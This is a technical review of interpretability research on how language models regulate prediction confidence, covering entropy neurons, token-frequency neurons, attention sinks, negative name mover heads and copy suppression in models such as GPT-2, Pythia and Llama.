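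Entropy neurons first seemed important because of their large weights, but that argument doesn't carry over to Llama 3 8B. The neurons there could still make large writes, since the size of a write is the norm of the output weights multiplied by the activation. Llama models use a gated MLP, in which the activation is the product of two terms and can be large even when the output weights are modest. Measuring the writes on real text would show whether they are large. Ablating the candidates changed the model's answers to questions about contradicted facts more than almost any random ablation of the same size, so the neurons do have some function. The contrast with random neurons was weaker in Mistral 7B and Pythia 1.4B, which fits Pythia's weaker results in the earlier tests.

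Stolfo and colleagues suspect that architecture and training settings explain the differences between model families, and they examined one setting, dropout. Dropout randomly sets some activations to zero during training, which favors storing information redundantly. If the unembedding matrix is redundant, some of its directions add nothing new, so it has a null space. The researchers compared two versions of Pythia 160M that were identical except that one was trained with dropout on the residual stream. The unembedding matrix of the dropout version had generally lower singular values, and the gap was widest for the ten or so smallest. Dropout therefore seems to enlarge the null space.

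The comparison covers only one pair of small models and only their unembedding matrices. Stolfo and colleagues hypothesize that a larger null space encourages entropy neurons to form, but they did not count these neurons or measure their effects in the two models. They also note that models without dropout may have entropy neurons too.

All these tests used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the newest models tested, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, came out in 2024. It is still unclear how far the mechanism extends to the much larger models now in use.

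### Attention sinks in the same directions

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) found that the directions at the bottom of the spectrum have a second use in the Llama 2 models. Cancedda called these directions dark, by analogy with dark matter, because methods that translate the residual stream into tokens mostly miss what they contain. They make up the bottom 5% of the spectrum, or about 205 directions in Llama 2 7B, compared with the 40 that Stolfo and colleagues used.

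Cancedda first asked whether the components that write into the dark directions are useless, since training might have steered their output to where it could do no harm. The same could be suspected of entropy neurons. To test this, Cancedda removed the dark part of the signal at various points in Llama 2 13B and measured the loss on 405 text samples. The loss rose steeply, especially after removals in the early layers, whereas removing useless signals would have left it about the same.

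The signals support attention sinks. An attention head's weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to attend to still has to attend somewhere, and most such heads attend to the first token. In Llama 2 13B, the MLP in layer 3 writes a vector with a very large norm at the first position, almost entirely in the dark directions. This vector attracts the spare attention and remains until the last few layers erase it.

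To confirm the link, Cancedda swapped the dark parts of the residual stream between different texts. This disturbs every position except the first, whose content is the same for all texts, and the steep rise in loss disappeared. The rise came back when Cancedda removed the dark part at the first position only. With the dark band left intact, removing a quarter of the other directions after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74 nats.

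Attention sinks and entropy neurons can both use these directions without conflict because they do so in different places. Attention sinks depend on a large vector at the first position in the middle layers, while entropy neurons write in the last layer and at any position. Both rely on the fact that a large vector in these directions does not favour any particular token. The formula for the logits also gives a possible reason why the last layers erase the sink vector: if it remained at the final normalization, it would shrink all the logits at the first position and make the model's prediction there nearly flat.

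### Taking the normalization out

If entropy neurons work by changing the denominator of the final normalization, they should stop working in a model whose denominator is constant. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built such models in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, and their results are the strongest independent test of the mechanism. They replaced the denominator in every LayerNorm of GPT-2 with a fixed number, the average over many tokens. Replacing all the denominators at once ruins the model, so they replaced them one at a time, ending with the final normalization, and fine-tuned on web text in between. GPT-2 medium took 500 training steps of about half a million tokens each. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy for the same number of steps without changing its LayerNorms. On held-out web text, the model without LayerNorm had a loss of 2.76 nats, against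 2.74 for the control.

Baroni and colleagues then looked for entropy neurons, which they call confidence neurons, by dividing each last-layer neuron's weight norm by its LogitVar. The same three neurons had the highest ratios in the original GPT-2 medium, the control and the model without LayerNorm. The researchers mean-ablated these neurons on 1,000 sequences from the Pile, a large text collection. In the original model, ablating any one of the three raised the loss. Ablating all three together lowered the entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. The effects were weaker in the control and disappeared in the model without LayerNorm.

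This result was partly inevitable, because a vector in the null space cannot change the logits when the denominator is constant, whatever its size. But the neurons' weights also have a small component outside the null space, and if that component had been important, some effect would have remained. None did, so these neurons affect the original model's output almost entirely through the normalization.

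The model without LayerNorm also shows that weights alone are not enough to identify a working entropy neuron. Its three neurons kept their large norm and low LogitVar through the fine-tuning, and the null space hardly changed, but the neurons no longer had any effect. A search based only on weights, like those used to find candidates in newer models, would still have selected them.

GPT-2 medium also became more confident without LayerNorm. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 nats to 2.53. Its calibration error rose to 0.034. The paper gives the original model's error as 0.0019, but this must be a misprint for 0.019, because the reported confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020. With that correction, the error nearly doubled rather than rising eighteenfold.

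The entropy fell by about 12%, but ablating the three strongest neurons in the original model lowers it by little more than 3%, so the disabled neurons may not account for the whole change. Weaker entropy neurons could explain some of the difference, as could the neurons' average contribution, which mean ablation leaves in place. Baroni and colleagues suspect further causes. Without normalization, the attention and MLP layers throughout the network receive inputs that vary more in size, which may make their estimates of uncertainty worse.

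Removing LayerNorm also changed the attention sinks. The norm of the first token's vector grew from about 500 to 3,600 in the models with LayerNorm, but stayed between about 300 and 500 in those without it. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55.3% to 45.3%. Because the two models differ in so many ways, the fall in entropy does not measure the contribution of a few last-layer neurons alone.

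Baroni and colleagues came closer to separating the causes by ablating the top three entropy neurons in the control GPT-2 small model and comparing it with the model without LayerNorm. The ablation was enough to reproduce that model's average confidence, with both entropies at about 2.785 nats, but the losses still differed by 0.06 nats.

In GPT-2 XL, the largest model converted, the link between LayerNorm and confidence nearly disappears. The entropy was 2.396 nats in the original, 2.381 without LayerNorm and 2.358 in the control, so ordinary fine-tuning made the model more confident than removing LayerNorm did. The calibration error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025. The paper also reports that ablating the top three neurons in the original GPT-2 XL made confidence "increase rather than decrease", unlike in the smaller models. But ablation had also increased confidence in GPT-2 medium, where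 it lowered the entropy. Either the paper's sentence has the direction reversed or there was no difference to report. Until someone repeats the measurement, GPT-2 XL is weak evidence either way.

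## Token-frequency neurons

An entropy neuron that shrinks the logits moves the prediction toward making every token equally likely. This is a poor guess about text, because "the" is far more likely than "saffron" even when the context gives no clue. Stolfo and colleagues therefore looked for neurons that regulate confidence by moving the prediction toward or away from the unigram distribution, which gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. They found last-layer neurons that raise or lower each logit in proportion to the log frequency of its token, and named them token-frequency neurons.

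### The unigram distribution as a fallback

If the context carries no information about the next token, the true distribution is how often each token occurs, so the unigram distribution has the lowest average loss of any prediction. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, compare this to guessing the next word in a language one doesn't know. In the earlier example, "the" made up 90% of the training text, "salt" 9% and "saffron" 1%. Without context, predicting these frequencies gives an average loss of 0.36 nats, while giving each token a probability of one third gives 1.10.

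Models learn this fallback early in pretraining, and Stolfo and colleagues checked whether a fully trained model still uses it. They chose Pythia 410M because they could count the tokens in its public training text, the Pile. On 10,000 tokens, they compared the entropy of each prediction with its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unigram distribution. The divergence tended to be smaller when the entropy was higher.

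This is weaker evidence than it seems, since almost any spread-out prediction is closer to the unigram distribution than a confident one is. With the three tokens above, the divergence is 4.20 nats for a prediction of 98% for "saffron" and 1% for each of the others, but only 0.74 nats for three equal probabilities, which don't depend on token frequency. A better test would measure how strongly token frequencies affect each prediction.

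### The frequency direction

Let $f_i$ be the frequency of token $i$ and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. Stolfo and colleagues take the log frequencies and subtract their average:

$$v_i = \log f_i - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_j \log f_j$$

The vector $v$ has one entry per token, positive for common tokens and negative for rare ones. Suppose a component adds $b$ times this vector to the logits. The softmax exponentiates the logits, which turns $b \log f_i$ into a factor of $f_i^{\,b}$. The subtracted average becomes a factor that is the same for every token, so it cancels, and the new probabilities are

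$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\, f_i^{\,b}}{\sum_j p_j\, f_j^{\,b}}$$

The shift therefore multiplies each token's probability by its frequency raised to the power $b$, then rescales the results to sum to one. If all the logits start out equal, $b = 1$ gives the unigram distribution.

In the example, $v$ is −2.23 for "saffron", −0.04 for "salt" and 2.27 for "the". After "She flavoured the rice with", the model assigned them probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. With $b = 0.5$, the factors are the square roots of the token frequencies, which are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.95. Multiplying the probabilities by these factors gives 0.084, 0.034 and 0.040, and dividing by their sum gives 0.53, 0.22 and 0.25, as before. With $b = -0.5$, the factors are 10, 3.3 and 1.05, and the probability of "saffron" rises to 0.95.

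The unembedding matrix has a direction that produces this kind of shift. In *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024) predicted the log of a token's average probability from its row of the matrix, with an $R^2$ of 0.86 to 0.89 in GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-J. By editing a token's row along this direction, they scaled its average probability up or down by as much as twentyfold.

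Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, fitted corpus frequencies instead. They searched for the residual-stream vector $d$ whose logits $W_U d$ best match the log frequencies. In 14 models with 410 million to 405 billion parameters, the fit explained 75% to 92% of the variance. They then split the normalized final vector into $\lambda d$ and a remainder at right angles to it, so that approximately

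$$p_i \propto f_i^{\,\lambda}\, L_i$$

where $L_i$ comes from the remainder. At $\lambda = 1$ the frequencies enter at full strength, at 0 they drop out, and below 0 the term favours rare tokens.

In 200 Wikipedia passages, $\lambda$ started high and fell as the context grew. It stayed high when Liu and colleagues shuffled the tokens, so length alone doesn't lower it. When they switched to a second article partway through a passage, $\lambda$ jumped at the switch and then fell again. After about 250 tokens, it averaged 0.86 in Llama 3.2 1B, 0.44 in the 3B model and 0.17 in Llama 3.1 8B, and was slightly negative in the 70B model. These results are much better evidence of a fallback than the correlation with entropy. Raising $\lambda$ directly in Llama 3.2 3B also moved predictions toward the unigram distribution, while changes of the same size along random directions had little effect.

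It is less clear that reducing $\lambda$ makes a model more accurate. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, multiplying $\lambda$ by 0.65 raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct from 87.7% to 89.4%. Only two of the nine models Liu and colleagues tried improved significantly, even though the researchers picked the best multiplier for each model after seeing the results. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) removed the unigram direction from Llama 3 8B on tasks where the model favors common answers over correct ones, such as counting letters, where it prefers multiples of ten. This did not significantly improve its performance. The preference for round numbers may depend on what usually appears in such answers, which overall token frequencies don't capture.

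### Holding the frequency component constant

To find neurons that act through $v$, Stolfo and colleagues adapted their test for entropy neurons. They mean-ablated each last-layer neuron of Pythia 410M and measured the change in loss. They then repeated the measurement with the logits' component along $v$ restored to its original value. If $z$ stands for the original logits and $z'$ for the logits after ablation, the corrected logits are

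$$\tilde{z} = z' + \frac{(z - z') \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

The fraction measures how much of $v$ the ablation removed, and the last term restores it. If a neuron only added a multiple of $v$, the correction would undo the ablation completely and the loss wouldn't change. If a neuron only boosted "saffron", ablating it would still have nearly its full effect, because one token makes up a tiny part of $v$ in a real vocabulary. As before, one minus the ratio of the two effects estimates the share that acts through the frequency direction.

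Some neurons had a substantial share, and ablating them changed the divergence from the unigram distribution about as much as ablating some of the entropy neurons. For five selected neurons, the effect on the loss dropped considerably when the frequency component was held constant. But the test doesn't cleanly separate the two kinds of neuron. An entropy neuron shrinks all the logits, including their component along $v$, so holding that component constant can remove part of its effect too.

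Stolfo and colleagues repeated the test on Pythia 1B and GPT-2 small, where the share reached about 0.6. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, so the researchers estimated its token frequencies from 500 million tokens of a public imitation. In GPT-2 small, the entropy neurons changed the divergence far more than the token-frequency neurons did, so token-frequency neurons may matter less in that model. Both models also had neurons with clearly negative shares, meaning their effect along $v$ opposes their other effects.

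There is much less evidence for token-frequency neurons than for entropy neurons. It comes from one paper, which studied three models, the largest with a billion parameters, and examined only one neuron in a detailed case study. Nobody appears to have tested the mechanism independently, as Baroni and colleagues did for entropy neurons.

Liu and colleagues consider the direction more fundamental than the neurons. In their account, a token-frequency neuron is one of many possible components that write along $d$, and an attention head could do the same. They argue this from the algebra and don't measure individual neurons. The two approaches also don't measure quite the same thing, because the unembedding doesn't preserve angles, so a neuron that writes at right angles to $d$ can still shift the logits along $v$. For the same reason, $\lambda$ may miss some of a model's reliance on frequency.

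### Neuron 23.417

The neuron that Stolfo and colleagues studied most closely is number 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M. For tokens that the model predicted correctly, they compared its output before and after ablating the neuron. The neuron's activity raised the entropy of the output and moved it closer to the unigram distribution. It also raised the loss, as expected when a model becomes less confident in a correct prediction.

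The neuron's output weights have a negative projection onto the frequency direction, so it lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. One would expect a move toward the unigram distribution to do the opposite.

The two findings are compatible because the shift required depends on the initial prediction. Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 0.968, "salt" 0.031 and "saffron" 0.001. These are the token frequencies raised to the power 1.5 and rescaled, so the prediction favours common tokens even more than the unigram distribution does. A shift with $b = -0.5$ reduces the power to 1, which gives the token frequencies themselves, 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The entropy rises from 0.15 to 0.36 nats and the divergence from the unigram distribution falls from 0.05 to zero, even though "the" has lost probability.

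Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model, on average, predicts common tokens more than their frequency warrants, and that the neuron corrects this. That may be right, but their plot covers only correct predictions, which probably include many easy function words. When "the" really is very likely, a well-calibrated prediction also gives it more probability than the unigram distribution does, so suppressing "the" would reduce the divergence between the two even if the model had no overall bias.

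*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger Pythia 12B over-predicts frequent words, but it counts only the top prediction in each context. By this measure, even a calibrated model appears to over-predict common words. If "the" is the top prediction in a hundred contexts, each time with a probability of 0.4, it is counted a hundred times but is correct in only about forty. A fairer test would compare each token's average probability with its frequency, with and without neuron 23.417.

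The neuron can also make the model more confident. In the rice example, where the rare word "saffron" is the most likely next word, a shift with $b = -0.5$ reduces the entropy from 0.52 to 0.21 nats. Stolfo and colleagues found this effect on passages that repeat earlier text. The neuron became more active there, and clipping its activation raised the entropy. Its activity tended to lower the loss where it was already low and raise it where it was high, which is the opposite of hedging. A likely reason is that the most likely next token in copied text is often fairly rare, so promoting rare tokens sharpens the prediction.

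### Frequency in biases and outlier dimensions

A bias added directly to the logits could favour common tokens by a constant amount, so a model doesn't need a neuron that responds to context for this. Meister and colleagues point out that the ideal bias without context is each token's log frequency. But in the translation models they trained, a bias that started at zero hardly changed during training, so these models must store frequency elsewhere. Starting the bias at the log frequencies instead gave equal or better translations on five of six datasets.

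GPT-2 has no such bias, but its final LayerNorm adds the learned vector $\beta$, which shifts the logits by $W_U\beta$ in every context. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, removed $\beta$ and compared the model's average prediction with the corpus frequencies. The divergence rose from 0.14 to 0.83 in GPT-2 small and to 0.34 in GPT-2 medium, but only to 0.17 in the two largest models, which therefore depend much less on $\beta$. The vector also adapts to new text. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 small on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the correlation between the shift from $\beta$ and the word frequencies in those abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62.

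Llama models use RMSNorm and have no $\beta$, but their outlier dimensions provide a similar constant push. Macocco and colleagues define these as coordinates of the last layer's output that take extreme values on at least half of all inputs. Pythia 12B has 36 of them out of 5,120. Setting them to zero lowered its next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. With only these 36 coordinates left, the model predicted "the" in 15,272 of 50,000 contexts.

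The push from the outlier dimensions hardly depends on context. Even when Pythia 12B correctly predicts "States", these dimensions strongly favour "the", and the other coordinates have to outweigh them. Five of the eight models tested show this pattern, including Llama 3 8B. Macocco and colleagues leave open whether the outlier dimensions and token-frequency neurons are part of the same mechanism. Mean ablation leaves any constant push in place, so the test for token-frequency neurons measures only variation around it.

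Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, mean-ablated last-layer neurons in Pythia 410M and measured the loss on rare words only. About 1.7% of the neurons affected this loss much more than the trend among the rest would predict. The researchers call these rare-token neurons. In *Distributed Specialization* (2025), they found a similar group of about 1% in several GPT-2 and Pythia models, but no such group when they measured the loss on common tokens. Because they selected rare-token neurons by how much ablation changed the loss, the group could include token-frequency neurons, entropy neurons and neurons that promote particular rare words. Repeating the ablations with the component along $v$ held constant would show how many act through token frequency.

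## Attention heads that lower the right answer in a name-completion task

Copy-suppression heads lower the logits of particular tokens, whereas entropy neurons and token-frequency neurons adjust the logits of the whole vocabulary. The best-known examples are two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the right answer in the name-completion task that Wang and colleagues studied.

### The task and its circuit

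The task is called indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 templates and 100 first names. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The right name's average probability was only 49%, since other words, such as "the", could also come next.

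The circuit detects which name is repeated, steers attention away from it and copies the other name. It detects the repeat at the second "John". From there, two duplicate-token heads, 0.1 and 3.0 (numbered by layer and head), attend to the first "John". Two induction heads also contribute by attending to the token just after the first "John". The residual stream at the second "John" then encodes that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred.

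Four heads in layers 7 and 8, called S-inhibition heads, move this information to the final position, where the model makes its prediction. It changes the queries of later heads so that they attend less to "John". Wang and colleagues separated the effect of the repeated name from that of its position by replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The logit difference came out at roughly

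$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ stands for the position and $S_{\text{tok}}$ for the name. Each is 1 when the information is intact and −1 when it points to the wrong name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much. With both inverted, the measured difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John".

Three name mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, attend mostly to "Mary" and raise the logit of whatever name they attend to. To test for this copying, Wang and colleagues multiplied the residual stream at a name by each head's output-value matrix and then by the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for these heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

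If the circuit relies on repetition, a second "Mary" should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%. Adding a similar sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%.

### The negative name mover heads

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that act directly on the output. They replaced one head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and left the other heads' outputs unchanged. Replacing a name mover's contribution lowered the logit difference, as expected, but replacing that of head 10.7 or 11.10 raised it greatly. These two heads and the three name movers had the strongest direct effects in the model.

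Wang and colleagues called heads 10.7 and 11.10 "negative name mover heads". They attend to "Mary" as the name movers do, but lower its logit. When the researchers repeated the copying test with the sign of the output reversed, the name was among the top five tokens 98% of the time, against 12% for an average head.

In the paper's appendix, a single negative head changed the logit difference more than a single name mover did. The difference was 4.07 without either negative head. Restoring only 10.7 reduced it to 3.13, and restoring only 11.10 to 3.27. Removing name mover 9.9 from the intact circuit lowered the difference from 2.62 to 2.26, and removing 10.0 as well lowered it to 1.91. However, backup heads partly replace a missing name mover, which makes it seem less important. The main text implies a difference of 3.10 for the intact circuit, not 2.62, so it is safest to compare the appendix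 figures only with each other.

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads might help the model "hedge" against confident mistakes, but they did not test this.

### What makes a component anti-task

An anti-task component is one whose contribution to a chosen task metric is negative. To make this exact, let $m(x)$ be a score for the model's output on prompt $x$, with higher values meaning better performance. Let $m_{-c}(x)$ be the score after mean-ablating component $c$. Over a set of prompts $D$, the component's contribution is

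$$\Delta_c = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\left[\,m(x) - m_{-c}(x)\,\right]$$

and the component is anti-task if $\Delta_c$ is below zero. Researchers can also apply the definition to direct effects alone, as in path patching. In either form, the label depends on both $m$ and $D$, and it carries no information about what the component does on other text or why training produced it.

Whether a head appears to help or hurt can depend on the metric. Suppose a head lowers the logit of the right answer, "Mary", by 1 and that of "John" by 3. The head is anti-task if scored by the logit of "Mary", but it increases the logit difference between the two names by 2. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) allows for this in multiple-choice questions by comparing the change in the correct option's logit with the average change across all the options. *How to use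 and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that the logit difference misses any component that changes both names' logits equally.

An entropy neuron would also count as anti-task here. If it shrinks all the logits by 5%, the average logit difference falls from 3.56 to 3.38. Any component that lowers confidence will tend to look harmful in this way on a task the model already does well. On the few prompts where the model prefers "John", the logit difference is negative, so shrinking the logits moves it toward zero and counts as an improvement. If the score is accuracy, the neuron has no effect, because the ranking stays the same.

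Measuring a head's effect by the probability of the right name can miss negative heads. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) examines a method that runs the model on a corrupted prompt and restores one component's output from the original run. Restoring a negative head should lower the probability of the right name. But one way of replacing the names had already reduced that probability to about 0.03, so it could barely fall further, and the test missed head 11.10. When the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names, the test missed both negative heads. The logit difference still revealed them, because it has no lower limit.

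The choice of metric can even make most of a network's heads appear to work against a task. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to improve later predictions, by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. In their small models, ablating most heads other than induction heads seemed to increase in-context learning. They attribute this to the damage making the model worse at ordinary prediction, which leaves more room for earlier text to help.

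### The same heads on other prompts

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 can be helpful on other prompts. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts that contradict a known fact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model repeated the false answer 96% of the time. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attended to the false answer and lowered its logit, together accounting for about 70% of the attention heads' direct effect against it. Ablating both reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. The same outputs make these heads pro-task if the task is to give the true answer and anti-task if it is to follow the redefinition.

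The heads don't seem to distinguish true statements from false ones. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) put the true answer in the prompt instead of the false one and multiplied the two heads' attention to it. GPT-2 small then repeated the true answer less often, in under 90% of cases with a multiplier of 5 and under 70% with a multiplier of 10. Multipliers this large push the heads well outside their normal range, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of their effect than of its usual size.

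Campregher and colleagues also found that in 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject already contains the true answer, as "Apple Watch" contains "Apple". With contradicted facts and a multiplier of 10, the model gave the true answer in 71% of these cases, but in only 23% of the others. The heads suppress a competing answer, so the model still needs another source for the right one.

In the larger Pythia 6.9B, how a head is classified can depend even on the subject matter. Head 24.5 favours the copied falsehood when the answer is a location and the true answer when it is a language. Its average contribution across the dataset is close to zero, so a researcher who looked only at the average would probably ignore it.

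Evidence from newer models is limited. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski (2025) repeated the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and found its heads much less specialized. The false answer's logit was also much lower when prompts did not repeat the false statement word for word. Heads with roles as distinct as those of 10.7 and 11.10 may be less common in other models, and their effects are easier to see with prompts that encourage copying.

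Almost any late head can look harmful on a narrow enough sample of ordinary web text. McDougall and colleagues found that the direct effect of head 10.7 raises the loss on almost as many tokens as it lowers it on, even though the head reduces the loss on average. Most heads in the last three layers of GPT-2 small have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens. Head 8.10, one of the S-inhibition heads that help the model find the right name, has a harmful direct effect on more than half of tokens, but its average direct effect is still beneficial.

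### Anti-copying heads and suppression neurons

Other networks also contain components that lower the probability of a likely continuation. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues noticed a few heads that attend to the same place as an induction head but lower the logit of the token there. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", such a head would make "sat" less likely. Olsson and colleagues called these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and listed them among their unexplained results. On a test of copying, these heads count as anti-task because the test rewards only heads that raise the logit of the repeated token.

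Neurons can also lower the logits of particular tokens, but they do so without attending to earlier text. Gurnee and colleagues used direct logit attribution to find two kinds of neurons in the later layers. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. Suppression neurons lower the logits of a related set, such as tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. In five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random starting points, prediction neurons became more common after the middle layers, but suppression neurons became much more common at the very end. Five Pythia models showed largely the same pattern.

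Suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that suppresses years tends to fire just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it fires when a year is plausible but not certain, and that many prediction and suppression neurons with partly independent errors combine into a better-calibrated estimate. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but any neuron that responds to signs of an upcoming year would show the same timing. Ablating the neurons and checking the calibration of the model's predictions for years would be a more direct test.

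### A mistake, a hedge or a general function

The negative name mover heads lower the probability of the right answer on the name prompts. This is probably not an accident, such as a leftover from an earlier stage of training, because the effect is so consistent across names. Head 10.7 also lowers the loss on web text, so it is useful overall.

If the heads are a hedge, they must help mainly on other text. A logit difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, or a 97% probability for "Mary" if "Mary" and "John" were the only options. The model ranks the right name higher 99.3% of the time, so its choice between the two names is, if anything, underconfident, and lowering the logit of "Mary" makes this worse. Hedging could help on training text where names are harder to predict, but results on the name prompts can't establish that.

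There is better evidence that the heads have a general function that happens to lower the right answer in the name task. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 small sequences of 100 random tokens, each followed by the same 100 tokens again. Most of the name movers raised the logit of the correct next token and the negative heads lowered it, although the task involved no choice between names. McDougall and colleagues compared heads from several model families on repeated random tokens and on the name task. Among heads that lowered the right answer in both tasks, those with a stronger effect in one tended to have a stronger effect in the other. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 had the strongest effect in both. Together with the experiments on true and false statements, these results suggest that the heads oppose copying in general.

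A head that opposes copying in general could also be hedging, because it could lower the loss by correcting overconfident copies. To test this, researchers have to study the head on ordinary text, where the copied token is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

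## Copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text, and concluded that the head's main function is to lower a token's logit when earlier layers predict that token and it already appears in the text. They call this copy suppression. It would explain why the head lowers the logit for "Mary" in the name-completion task, since the name movers have usually predicted "Mary" before the head acts.

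### How the head works

The main example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". Components before layer 10 raise the logit of "love" because the word has just occurred. At "and", the head's query reflects this prediction, so the head attends back to "love". It then adds a vector to the residual stream that points away from the unembedding row for "love", which lowers that logit.

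Suppose the logits before this step are 3 for "love", 2 for "war" and 0 for "peace", so the probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. If the head lowers the logit for "love" by 2, the probabilities become 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, and the loss on "war" falls from 1.35 nats to 0.41. The head doesn't need to store the proverb, because "war" was already in second place and lowering "love" is enough to make it the most likely token.

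The same thing happens in ordinary text. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", earlier layers predicted another "Adobe", but the next word was "passwords".

To find out how common such cases are, McDougall and colleagues mean-ablated the head and took the 5% of tokens on which it had reduced the loss most. These tokens account for half of the head's total benefit. In 80% of a sample of them, a token from the context met three conditions: it was among the ten most likely predictions at the head's input, the two tokens the head attended to most, and the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. The predictions at the head's input come from the logit lens, which applies the model's unembedding to an intermediate layer. The sample covers only tokens on which the head helped a lot, so it doesn't show how the head behaves elsewhere.

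### Evidence from the weights

If the head suppresses copies in general, its weights should show this for most of the vocabulary. McDougall and colleagues represented each token $s$ by a vector $e_s$, the output of the first MLP when it receives only that token's embedding. Later layers seem to rely on this vector more than on the embedding. Deleting the embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP lowered GPT-2 small's loss from 3.047 to 3.044 nats.

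Two tables of numbers then describe the head:

$$O_{t,s} = W_U[t]\,W_{OV}\,e_s, \qquad A_{t,s} = W_U[t]\,W_{QK}\,e_s$$

$O_{t,s}$ is the change in the logit of token $t$ when the head attends only to token $s$, ignoring the final normalization. $A_{t,s}$ is the attention score that $s$ receives when the residual stream predicts $t$. Copy suppression requires the entries where $t$ and $s$ are the same token to be very negative in $O$ and very high in $A$ compared with the other entries.

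The first table fits copy suppression well. For 84.7% of tokens, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. Ten tokens are 0.02% of the vocabulary, so chance can't explain this. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "that" and "the".

McDougall and colleagues looked at cases in OpenWebText where the head gave an earlier token more than 10% of its attention. That token was among the ten most suppressed in 78% of these cases. In 42% of them, it was in the top ten but not first, and the most suppressed token was usually a closely related one, such as a plural or a capitalized form. In a passage about private prisons, for instance, the head attended to "prisons" and suppressed "prison". The researchers suggest the name "semantic copy suppression", although their rules for relatedness mostly capture variants of the same word.

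The second table fits even better. For 95.72% of tokens, a prediction of the token gives that same token the highest attention score in the vocabulary. But GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so a head that looked for earlier copies of the current token might produce a similar result. When the researchers replaced the predicted token's unembedding vector with the vector $e_t$ for a current token, the match became much weaker, so the head responds mainly to what the model predicts.

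These tables describe idealized inputs, which are simpler than real ones. When McDougall and colleagues reduced the head's input from important earlier tokens to the vectors $e_s$, its attention to those tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. Reducing the query to the predicted token's unembedding direction often lowered the attention too. Something else in the residual stream also affects where the head attends, and the researchers don't know what it represents.

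*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found the same role for head 10.7 using a different method. It split the attention output of GPT-2 small's layer 10 into separate features, some of which suppress tokens, and head 10.7 contributed the most to the suppressing features.

### What "76.9% explained" means

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect survived. At each position, the head's output is a sum with one term for each token it can attend to. The ablation changes this sum in two ways:

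- It keeps the terms for only the 5% of context tokens that the model predicts most strongly at that position, and replaces the others with their averages.
- It reduces each remaining term to its component along that token's own unembedding vector, and keeps this only if it lowers the token's logit.

In the proverb, little remains except a push against "love". The researchers compared the result with a full mean ablation of the head's direct effect on the logits:

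$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{CS}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{MA}}}$$

Each $\overline{D}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions after an ablation. $\overline{D}_{\text{CS}}$ is for the ablation that preserves copy suppression, and $\overline{D}_{\text{MA}}$ is for the full ablation. The result was 76.9%, so if the full ablation moved the predictions by 0.100 nats on average, the ablation that preserves copy suppression would move them by 0.023.

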